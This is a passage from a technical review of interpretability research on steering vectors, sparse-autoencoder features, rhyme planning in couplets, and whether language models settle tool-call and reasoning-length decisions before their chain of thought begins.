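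### A decoded direction that does steer

The same direction can be used both to read the output language and to control it. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran translated sentence pairs through seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, Srivastav computed the main directions of variation and kept the one that best separated the two languages. The steering vector was this direction, scaled by the average distance between the languages along it.

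In Qwen3.5-2B, adding the vector for Chinese at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in the output to 0.994, compared with 0.027 for a random vector of the same length. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the share to 0.001, while a random vector left it at 0.866. Steering gave near-complete control of the output language in both directions for at least one language pair in six of the models, all but the largest. Srivastav tested the largest at only a few layers, where steering worked well towards English but less well towards Chinese.

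Removing the language direction had much less effect than adding to it. When Srivastav removed it from a model writing Chinese, the output stayed Chinese for edits at early and middle layers, and changed mostly to English only for edits at the last layer. This suggests that the model also stores the language elsewhere, so the direction is enough to change the language but isn't needed to keep it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for medical questions. Erasing a decoded signal lowered performance by 3.6 points, so the model was using it to some extent, but adding a fixed vector along that signal didn't correct the model's errors. Testing only removal can therefore lead to a different conclusion about a variable than testing only addition.

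*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) also reports evidence of control without a readout. The paper studied function vectors, which are differences in mean activations between prompts with worked examples of a task and prompts without them. Adding such a vector can, for instance, make a model give the opposite of a word with no worked examples in the prompt. Nadaf tested 12 tasks in 6 models and checked whether the logit lens could find the correct answer at any intermediate layer of the unsteered run. Nadaf had expected to find cases where the answer was readable but steering failed, but this happened in only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model. In 10 others, steering worked although the logit lens couldn't find the answer. A small neural network trained as a probe found the answer in five of those ten, but not in the other five.

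These counts depend on a low threshold, since 10 per cent accuracy counted as success for either method. The likely explanation is that the vector contains an instruction rather than an answer. It worked best at layers 2 to 8, and later layers then computed the answer, which became readable only around layers 28 to 32. The answer therefore can't be read at the edited layer, though the task itself may well be readable there.

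*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) argues instead that a difference of means steers well where the concept is already aligned with the unembedding, citing evidence from 24 families of yes-or-no concepts. It treats a steering vector's effect as roughly the vector's projection through the unembedding. That is reasonable if the layers in between pass the vector on largely unchanged, but Nadaf's function vectors work because those layers process it. Even the vectors that steered with over 90 per cent accuracy gave an incoherent list of words when Nadaf projected them through the unembedding.

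### Features that respond to a token and features that promote one

A sparse autoencoder makes the difference between readout and control visible in its own weights. It is a network that researchers train to rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

a = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc), h ≈ W_dec·a + b_dec

Each entry of a is the activation of one feature, and σ sets most entries to zero. The encoder weights determine when a feature is active, and the decoder weights contain the vector that amplifying the feature adds to the residual stream. Reading a feature therefore uses the encoder, while steering with it uses the decoder. Training doesn't require a feature's encoder and decoder vectors to point in the same direction.

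People usually name a feature after the texts that activate it and then amplify it to steer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that this often picks the wrong features. For each feature in two Gemma 2 models, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder vector promotes most according to the logit lens. They then computed two scores:

- The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on the list.
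- The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the top-ranked token from the list after a neutral prompt.

A feature at layer 8 that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it moderately after "She saw a", the model continued with an ordinary sentence. When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, a feature at layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and its decoder vector promoted the word "hair". With suitable amplification, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, but with too much it wrote only "hair hair hair".

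Amplifying an input feature changes how the model interprets the preceding text, while amplifying an output feature changes what it writes next. A few features have high input and output scores, and these tend to promote words that go with their top tokens. For example, amplifying a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses".

Selecting features by output score improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered texts for the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction, the average for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-it rose from 0.293 with all features to 0.546 with only those scoring at least 0.1 for output. At layer 31 it rose from 0.387 to 0.470. The two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to lower scores published earlier. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07 at both layers.

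Input features were common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. Few layers remain after an edit in the last third, so amplifying an output feature there is much like editing the logits. Moving an edit from the logits to an early layer lets it affect more of the computation, but the feature edited there may well be one that only represents the input. The middle layers scored low on both measures but could still be useful for steering, because both scores rely on the logit lens, and Nadaf's function vectors show that a vector can steer without directly promoting any sensible words.

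### The wrong layer, strength or direction

A failed steering attempt may mean only that the researchers intervened in the wrong place, with the wrong strength or along the wrong vector. Srivastav's results support this objection. In Qwen3.5-9B, steering towards Chinese produced mostly Chinese text without heavy repetition in only 6.6 per cent of outputs across all tested layers and strengths, while steering towards English succeeded in 82.5 per cent. Someone who had tried one random setting for Chinese would probably have concluded that the language direction doesn't steer.

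The best layers also depended on the language pair. In Qwen3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23, while steering from English to Spanish also worked at layers 5 to 7. The method used to compute the vector mattered too. With edits of equal size, Srivastav's direction turned English into Chinese in 24.5 per cent of cases, compared with 11.2 per cent for a difference of means.

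The objection applies strongly to the Gemma experiment, which tested one direction at one layer and only at the last token. Walsh and Barkett argue that the strength of the push can't be the problem, because even a weak push should reverse its effect when the sign changes. This holds only if the vector changes the model's representation of the outcome, which they checked by asking Gemma directly whether the outcome was settled. Pushing towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers from 14 to 20 per cent, and pushing the other way lowered it to 12 per cent. The vector barely changed even these direct answers, so its failure to change the wagers doesn't show that the wagers are independent of the variable.

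Sharma and colleagues found that their null result depended on where they made the edit. They had trained the probe on the output of the final block. If they also ablated its directions there, the edit came too late to affect the attention step that uses the information. When they removed the directions from the queries and keys of the layer that finds the matching bracket, attention to the correct bracket, normally above 0.98, fell by 0.78 to 0.89.

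The steering vector may have failed on the grid-world agent because its direction was wrong or because it was applied in the wrong place. Swapping the whole state at the same tokens helps to distinguish these causes. If the swap had redirected most actions, the vector itself would be the likely problem. But the swap also failed in about four cases out of five, even at the best layer tested. It left the cached keys and values of all the earlier reasoning in place, and the model could still use them to choose its original action. The location therefore seems to have been a large part of the problem, and no direction taken from natural states at those tokens is likely to do much better than the swap.

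The objection applies least to Sadeghi and Becker's result, because they varied the direction and the layer while holding the side effect constant. But they make a more modest claim, that the best probe and the best steering vector differ, while many of the directions in between work for both probing and steering to some extent.

The objection can't be fully refuted, because no number of failed edits rules out that an untried vector would work. A large enough vector can also force almost any change, but it may do so by putting the model into a state that no prompt would produce. "Not steerable" therefore means not steerable with the edits tested so far. The experiments do show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which edit will work, so a probe that predicts a coming rhyme or tool call is evidence of a plan only when combined with an edit that changes the later text.

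## Rhymes chosen before the line is written

In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, but the words before it can be almost anything that makes sense. A model could write those words without regard to the rhyme and choose a rhyming word only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it. An edit at the end of the first line, before the model has written any of the second, can help distinguish these two cases. This has made couplets the standard test of planning in language models.

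### Forward and backward planning

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents a property of a later word, such as its rhyme, at an earlier position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts something as planning only if there is causal evidence for both parts. The representation must cause the model to produce the goal word later than the next token and to write a context that suits that word.

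Let s be the model's state at the end of the first line, w the words of the second line before the last one, and r the last word. Suppose an edit replaces s with s′, which belongs to a different rhyme family R′ (a set of words that all rhyme with each other), and the model then writes w′ instead of w. The two conditions become

forward planning: P(r in R′) is higher with s′ than with s

backward planning: P(r in R′ | w′) > P(r in R′ | w)

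The second condition does not specify which state the model can access when it chooses the last word. Studies specify different states and reach different conclusions.

Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". The state at "Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may prevent the answer. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the choice of "is" doesn't depend on "Austin". A successful probe isn't enough to show planning either, since a probe could predict far ahead in a sequence like 0, 2, 4, 6, which needs no planning.

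### The line break in Claude

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported the first causal evidence of rhyme planning, in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the model's MLPs with millions of features, few of which are active at once. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token between the two lines. The researchers suppressed both features and injected one for "green", at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a word's feature made the line end with that word in 70 per cent of cases.

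Maar and colleagues cite a case in which suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison that had led to "rabbit", so this example met both conditions.

The evidence was limited, however. Jacopin points out that the comparison of positions used a single poem and gave no numerical steering strength. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment, because neither the model nor the transcoder is public.

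Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to the same couplet with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into a vector. The description at the newline mentioned a rabbit. They edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then converted both versions into vectors and added the difference to the residual stream at the newline alone. When the added vector was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often.

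The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, including one that ended with a bracketed note about its humorous intent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that they may have edited the wrong layer, that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that the second network may have reconstructed it imperfectly. The edit also changed the topic from carrots to cheese, which by itself makes a mouse more likely, though it is a less convincing explanation for "house".

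### Steering the rhyme in open models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler edit, a difference of means, on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately. They collected first lines for ten rhyme families. To steer from one family to another, they averaged the residual stream over 85 lines from each, subtracted the original family's average from the target's, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added the result at one layer and one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. Each model then wrote 50 second lines for each of 20 new first lines.

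After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", for example, Gemma2 9B tended to end the next line with "every trick". When steered towards words that rhyme with "pain", it tended to end with "sun and rain". In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one. The main exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were among the worst at rhyming without steering.

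Steering at the last word worked in all the models, typically in the lower layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in some of their middle layers. A sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma2 9B fits this pattern. It is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after a first line ending in such a word, but not on the newline after the second line, where there is no further rhyme to prepare. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the words but not on the newline.

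Steering that works at the first line's last word is weaker evidence of planning than steering that works at the newline. The state at "brick" has to represent that word's sound anyway, because "brick" is the current input. If steering changes this to the sound of "pain", the model may simply continue as if the first line had ended in "pain", and select a rhyme only at the end of the second. Maar and colleagues' definition counts this as forward planning because the two last words share a rhyme family, even though the model may not have selected a rhyme in advance.

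This explanation is less plausible at the newline, because the newline has no sound of its own. Information about the rhyme can be there only if the model has copied it from the previous word.

### Information at the line break that most models don't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked whether the rhyme can be read at the newline and whether the model uses it there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. To test whether the rhyme can be read, they trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word, which came on average eight tokens after the newline. Control probes trained on ordinary text predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess from word frequencies.

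In couplets, the rhyme could be read much more accurately at the newline than at the first position of the second line, at least in large models. In Gemma-3, this advantage in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. The advantage was also clear in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but was not distinguishable from zero in those with up to 8 billion parameters. Ma and Rui point out that the rhyme could become easier to read at the newline in larger models without any planning, if the newline merely attends to the rhyme word and nothing later uses the result.

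They tested this with activation patching. One prompt began with "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and another was identical except that "fear" replaced "fright". They copied the state at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the completed line now rhymed with "fear". Because the prompts already included the first few words of the second line, a patch at the newline couldn't work by changing that line's first word.

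In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers and much less well from about layer 30 onwards. Patching the newline became more effective at the same depth, and at layer 33 it produced the other rhyme in 63 per cent of completions. In the other 13 models, patching the newline had almost no effect, even though the rhyme was clearly readable there in several of them. Patching the last word worked in most models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

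Ma and Rui also traced how the rhyme gets to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. They ranked attention heads by how strongly the newline attends to the last word, and took the top five, all in layers 28 and 30. Then they patched in two stages:

1. They ran the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced, and saved what the five heads wrote at the newline.
2. They ran the original prompt again with nothing changed except the output of these heads at the newline, where they inserted the saved values.

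In the second run, information about the new rhyme could reach the second line only through these five heads. The model still produced the new rhyme in 57 per cent of completions, about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect. All these patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, and at layer 33 the success rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across pairs.

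Maar and colleagues found two heads in layers 30 and 31 of Gemma2 9B that attend from the second line of a couplet back to the first line's last word and the newline after it. When the researchers copied only these heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one, they recovered 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations in four couplets. The heads attended to these positions throughout the second line, but mattered only at a few places, usually near its end.

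### A stress test on small models

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using publicly available transcoders. An edit at the newline had no effect on the rhyme in any of them. The edit worked at the last token of the prompt, or in one case the token before it, where the next word was the rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, it raised the probability of "around" there from about 5 in 100 million to 48 per cent. The features it used were normally inactive at that position, so suppressing them didn't remove a plan. The edit only added directions that promote or demote particular words, much as a logit edit does.

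*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally presented the same kind of spike as a replication of Anthropic's planning site. A later correction kept the finding that the edit works at only one position, but withdrew the claim that this position corresponds to the newline in Claude.

Jacopin then ended the prompt at the newline and steered there. The model now had to write the whole last line. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of that line in 703 of 720 samples. Steering didn't redirect the rhyme at the end.

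Because the transcoder's features might have missed a plan, Jacopin also replaced the newline's whole state at every layer with the state from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could easily explain. The original rhyme appeared in about 30 per cent of lines with the patch and 28 per cent without it. Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed well enough for this test.

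| Study | Model | Edit at the line break | Effect on the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inject a word's feature | Line ends in the injected word in 70% of cases |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Add a vector from an edited description | Success about half the time, one couplet |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1–32B | Add a difference of means | Pronounced only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
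| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6–70B | Replace the state at all layers | 67% in Gemma-3-27B, 0–7% in the others |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Replace the state at all layers | 0.9%, compared with 0.3% without the edit |

The studies' results on the newline are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. In both large comparisons, Gemma 27B uses the newline and the Qwen and Llama models don't. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B uses it too, and Ma and Rui's results don't conflict with this because they didn't test Gemma 2. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Gemma 2 9B uses the newline and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't.

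### Do the words in between lead to the rhyme?

The main disagreement is about backward planning, in which a model writes a line to lead to a rhyme it has already chosen. Maar and colleagues tested for this by taking a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removing its last word and the whole first line, and asking the model to complete what was left. If the model had written the line to lead to a rhyme with "brick", it should supply such a word more often than chance, and all 23 models did. When the researchers repeated the test with lines written under steering, the models supplied the new rhyme about as often as they had supplied the original rhyme without steering.

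This shows that the words of a line make its rhyme more likely, but not necessarily because the model planned the sound. Rhyme families also have typical subjects. Many words that rhyme with "night" concern light and darkness, so a steering vector for this family may also push the text towards that subject. Steering towards this family changed one of Gemma2 9B's lines from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". "Golden" makes "light" likely, but a push towards the subject of light could have produced both words.

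Hanna and Ameisen tested backward planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They reduced the activity of rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified features taken from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the two largest models, the new rhyme appeared in about 40 per cent of lines. The edit worked fairly well, given that the 14-billion-parameter model produced a correct rhyme only about 60 per cent of the time without steering.

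They then removed the last word from the original and the steered lines and had the model complete both with steering still on. If the steered words had made the new rhyme more likely, it should have appeared more often after them, but it appeared about equally often after both. In the original line the words were unchanged, so steering could affect the last word only through the cache, as in the fixed-text experiments above. In Qwen-3, steering therefore changed the rhyme mainly through the cache and little through the words in between.

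Steering did change the intermediate words in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, where steered lines diverged from the original earlier than randomly resampled lines did. In the two smallest models, it changed them no more than random resampling did. But a line can change without leading up to the new rhyme any better, and Hanna and Ameisen's second condition requires that improvement.

The mechanism Hanna and Ameisen found explains why a Qwen-3 model needs little preparation to rhyme. As the model approaches the end of the second line, features for "near the end of a line" become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model picks up the sound it has to match. When they amplified these features early in the line, larger models rhymed more than two words too soon and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

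They did find signs of planning over short distances. Some features promoted a specific word before the model reached it, and amplifying one for "night" in a plain story could make the model write "in the night". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of such outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to it.

The two studies' measurements can both be correct. Without the first line, the last word depends entirely on w or w′, so even a weak influence from those words shows up. With the first line and the steering, the model has a much stronger source for the rhyme, and the same weak influence may make no visible difference. Hanna and Ameisen's edit may also have missed some of the rhyme information, since their method of finding rhyme features had only moderate recall. Maar and colleagues' difference of means doesn't depend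 on finding such features.

### What steering and patching each measure

Patching tests whether the natural difference between two prompts at one position is enough to change the rhyme. Steering tests whether later layers respond to that direction at all, since researchers can make a steering vector stronger than any natural difference. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui changed the rhyme in 63 per cent of completions with the best single-layer patch at the newline, and in 85 to 95 per cent with a steering vector scaled by 1.5. The prompts differed, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but one would expect steering to have the larger effect.

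Neither method shows that a model needs the newline. Editing only the newline leaves the keys and values at the last word of the first line unchanged, and the model can attend to them directly. A failed patch therefore shows that the model follows the last word when the two positions carry different rhymes. The newline might still contribute when they carry the same one.

Maar and colleagues blocked later positions in Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word, the newline, or both. The model could no longer rhyme well when both were blocked. It still rhymed and planned well when only one was blocked, although the lines led to their rhymes most reliably with no blocking. Gemma3 27B can therefore get the rhyme from either position. The same test on Llama-3.1-70B would show whether the readable rhyme at its newline is unused or a backup.

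Studies also differ in what they count as a successful edit. Most work on open models tried to make the line end with any word from a chosen rhyme family, while Anthropic aimed for a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", two words in the same family, they changed the probability of either word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B. At the line break, these models seem to represent the required sound more strongly than any particular word.

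To settle the dispute, researchers would have to run all these edits on the same couplets in the same models, including Gemma2 9B and a model with more than 70 billion parameters. To locate the plan, they would patch the last word, the newline and both together, then block attention to each. To test for backward planning, they would combine each version of the line, w and w′, with each state, s and s′, and also test both versions without a first line. Matching the subjects of the two rhyme families would help to separate the effect of sound from that of topic. If w′ then favoured the new rhyme only when the first line was missing, the model would be choosing words that favour its rhyme without relying on them.

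### Output edits and rhymes in generated text

None of these couplet studies compares its edit with a matched logit edit. Such a test would let the model write its line normally, then raise the logits of words from R′ at the last word. A large enough bias would produce the new rhyme nearly every time but couldn't change the earlier words, so any advantage of the residual-stream edit must lie in how well the rest of the line fits. Given Hanna and Ameisen's results, that advantage would probably be small in Qwen-3, whose steered lines set up the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. It could be larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the edits changed the structure of the sentence.

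Jacopin's experiment comes close to the opposite comparison, which forces a token at the start of the line. The edit was in the residual stream, but its main effect was the same as forcing the line to begin with "around". A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about", the last word of the line before. The patching test found no usable rhyme information at that model's newline, but the model could find its rhyme by attending to "about" when it reached the end of the line. Changing an output token can therefore fail to steer later text even when the model has no plan, because the model still has access to the prompt.

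The rhyme also gives only limited support to the idea that prefill determines the answer. In these experiments the first line is part of the prompt, so the model processes its last word and the line break during prefill. But prefill determines the rhyme sound more than the words. Maar and colleagues sampled four completions from Gemma2 9B after the line about the brick house. All four rhymed with "brick", but three ended in "trick" and one in "stick", and the rest of the line differed each time.

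When a model writes a whole poem, it generates most of the line breaks itself. The sound that the second line of a couplet must match isn't fixed until the model samples the last word of the first line. Any plan for the second line therefore forms during decoding and can be edited only after the first line is finished.

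## Choices encoded before the answer begins

Planning a rhyme fixes one word, or only its sound. The strong form of the claim is that prefill determines the answer and the logits only express it. This would also cover larger choices, such as whether a model uses a tool and which answer it gives. Reasoning models are a good test of this claim because they write a chain of thought, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before they answer. If prefill settles the outcome, the outcome should already be readable at the end of the prompt, and the chain of thought shouldn't change it.

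### What a successful probe may have found

Suppose a probe at the last prompt position correctly predicts whether a model will call a search tool. The choice may already be settled, with the model's state favouring the call so strongly that the reasoning won't overturn it. But the probe may only be forecasting from the prompt. Requests for tomorrow's weather usually lead to a tool call and requests for a poem usually don't, so a probe that distinguishes them will do well even if the choice isn't settled yet. Or, mainly when a probe is placed inside the reasoning, the model may be about to write the tool's name and the probe may be detecting that next word.

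To check whether a probe is only forecasting the answer from the prompt, researchers can train a second classifier on the prompt's text alone, and compare prompts of similar topic and difficulty. A simple text classifier may miss information that a language model extracts, so a stricter control would use a different model's activations on the same prompt. To check whether the probe is only detecting an imminent word, they can train a second probe at the same positions to predict the next candidate the model will mention, and test it where that candidate isn't the final answer. Even if both controls are passed, establishing a commitment also requires showing that an edit confined to prefill changes the outcome.

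Sampling also limits what any probe of prefill can achieve. The prefill state is a fixed function of the prompt x, so for a yes-or-no outcome D

best possible accuracy on prompt x = max( P(D = yes | x), P(D = no | x) )

If a model calls the tool in 60 per cent of samples from one prompt, prefill has not settled the choice, and no probe can predict it correctly more than 60 per cent of the time on that prompt. But getting the same outcome in every sample doesn't prove that prefill settled it. A model may always answer "408" to 17 × 24 without having computed it before it starts to write.

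### Reasoning length and tool calls

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted how many tokens a model would use for reasoning. They recorded the residual stream at the marker that opens the reasoning, before the model had generated anything, and fitted a linear regression at each layer. The prompts came from MATH, a set of mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, predicted and actual lengths had a correlation above 0.8 on held-out problems, and later layers gave better predictions.

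The correlation was 0.84 for one of the models, so the prompt state accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in length. Much of this could be a forecast based on difficulty, since models reason longer about harder problems. The correlation pools all five difficulty levels, so a probe that only detects hard problems would do fairly well. Correlations within each level would show how much remains when difficulty is held constant. The regression also predicted longer reasoning for everyday questions when the researchers applied an attack that makes models overthink, but the attack changes the prompt, so a text classifier might have detected it too.

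In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied the yes-or-no decision of whether to call a tool in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two benchmarks. In When2Call, the model gets a request and a list of tools, and should call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. They built the other benchmark from BFCL, a test of tool use, by combining prompts where an available tool fits the request with prompts where none does.

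A linear probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random case with a tool call than to a random case without one. Chance is 0.5. Before the first reasoning token, the AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth. It fell early in the reasoning but was close to 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end in over 80 per cent of cases.

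Some of these decisions can be predicted from the prompt alone. In When2Call, the list of tools can be empty, so there is nothing to call. In the BFCL benchmark, a probe could succeed by recognising which of the two sets a prompt came from. The AUROC alone can't distinguish predicting a decision from the prompt and detecting one the model has already made, and a text-only classifier would have been the obvious comparison. The early fall in AUROC isn't strong evidence against a commitment either. Reasoning tends to open with the same few words whatever the decision, so those positions may carry little information about it while the cache still holds that information at the prompt positions.

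### Steering that ran on into the answer

Both groups followed their probes with steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a difference of means at the last prompt position, between prompts that led to a tool call and prompts that didn't. They then added or subtracted it to produce or suppress a call in 100 held-out cases for each direction. They summarise the result as flips in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. At the greatest strength, the rates were:

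| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed, with reasoning (%) | Calls suppressed, without reasoning (%) | Calls produced, with reasoning (%) | Calls produced, without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 18 | 62 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 20 | 53 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | – | 21 | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | – | 79 | – |

A vector of similar size for an unrelated true-or-false decision did not flip any decisions, so the vector's direction matters, not just its size. But although the original vector came from the prompt, the researchers added it during both prefill and decoding, so it also acted on every token of the reasoning. The results therefore show that the direction influences the decision, but not that the decision was in place before the reasoning began.

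With reasoning switched off, the same vector flipped fewer of Qwen3-4B's decisions in all four comparisons in the table. This suggests that steering does more than reverse a choice made during prefill, because otherwise reasoning shouldn't make it more effective. The edit may have a larger effect because it acts on hundreds of extra tokens, or the reasoning may amplify a small initial effect.

When steered, Qwen3-4B usually produced reasoning that supported the new decision. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, it normally replied that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it reasoned that the user must want the volume control and set the volume to 100. When steered away from a call, it turned down a request for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, after a long passage of reasoning about the user not having named the state.

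Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models classify such changes. In 156 of the 161 cases where steering produced a call and both judges agreed on the category, the model either invented support for the call or acknowledged a constraint and then dismissed it. The test's design partly explains this, since it's hard to argue for an unsuitable tool without doing one or the other. When steering suppressed a call, the model more often reasoned at greater length or wavered between the options.

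Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation, in which the text justifies a choice made elsewhere. However, the vector was active while the model wrote the text, so steering may have changed the decision by changing the argument. Giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered model would help distinguish these explanations. If that model also called the tool, the words alone would be enough to produce the effect. Both explanations are plausible, because when Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues held the reasoning fixed, steering still flipped some answers, though fewer than when the model wrote freely.

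Sheng and colleagues made an even broader edit, adding a vector at every layer and every position. They computed the vector by averaging the differences between harder problems and the easiest ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model normally used about 7,000 reasoning tokens. Subtracting the vector reduced this to about 1,000, and accuracy fell from 34 to 6 per cent. Adding it raised the length to about 8,400 and accuracy to 40 per cent. But in the 14-billion-parameter model, adding the vector at the same strength made the reasoning shorter.

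An edit at every position can change the length of a text that nobody planned. Suppose a model stops reasoning with the same small probability s at each token. Then

expected length = 1 / s

and a vector that halves s at every step doubles the expected length, although no length is stored anywhere. Sheng and colleagues found that adding their vector did lower the logit of the marker that closes the reasoning. They argue that this is a result of planning, because it also raised the logits of words such as "Wait", and because rescaling the closing marker's logit directly was much less reliable. That makes a simple change in s an incomplete explanation, but it doesn't show when the model settled on a length.

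A better test would add the vector only at prompt positions in one run, only during decoding in a second, and throughout in a third. The couplet experiments that patched the line break come closer to this test because the line break was part of the prompt. For tool calls and reasoning length, the available steering results cover only the case where the vector is added throughout.

### Decisions that appear late

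Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used more of the necessary controls and got a different result. Qwen3-8B followed a conversation between several people and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. They trained linear probes to predict the decision at the end of the prompt and at four points in the reasoning. They compared examples within each family of situations, such as those calling for a factual correction, so that the probe couldn't succeed by recognising the kind of conversation. They also trained a classifier on the text alone.

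| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.631 |
| Residual stream at the end of the prompt | 0.664 |
| Residual stream 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through the reasoning | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Residual stream at the close of the reasoning | 0.976 |

Until the last quarter of the reasoning, the probe did hardly better than the text classifier. The jump at the end is less informative than the flat stretch before it. By then the model has written its reasons and is about to output the decision, so the probe could be detecting what the text already says or what the next token will be.

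The kind of situation could be read from the model's state much earlier. A probe that distinguished five kinds was right about half the time at the end of the prompt but only about a third of the time at the end of the reasoning, where chance was 20 per cent in both cases. The prompt state can therefore hold readable information that bears on a decision even when the decision itself can't be read there.

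A failed probe can't prove that the information is absent, but for comparison Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the same model to output its decision immediately. In this version, a probe at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text, so the method can find an early decision when a model makes one. With reasoning switched off, the original model spoke in almost every case, including 99 per cent of those where it should have stayed silent. Reasoning reduced that figure to 23 per cent, so for this model the decision depended heavily on the chain of thought.

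The late result comes from 196 short contexts of three lines each. With full conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond what was in the text, though the decision was still much easier to read after the reasoning. The architecture doesn't fix this timing, since training alone moved a readable decision in their fine-tuned model from the end of the reasoning to the end of the prompt. Something similar may explain why this task differs from tool calls, where the list of available tools is often enough to determine the decision.

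Branching tests avoid probes altogether. In Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, two Qwen 2.5 models solved 200 school mathematics problems step by step. Garcia cut off the reasoning after each step and asked for the final answer at once. The share of correct answers was:

| Model | Question only | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
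| 3 billion parameters | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

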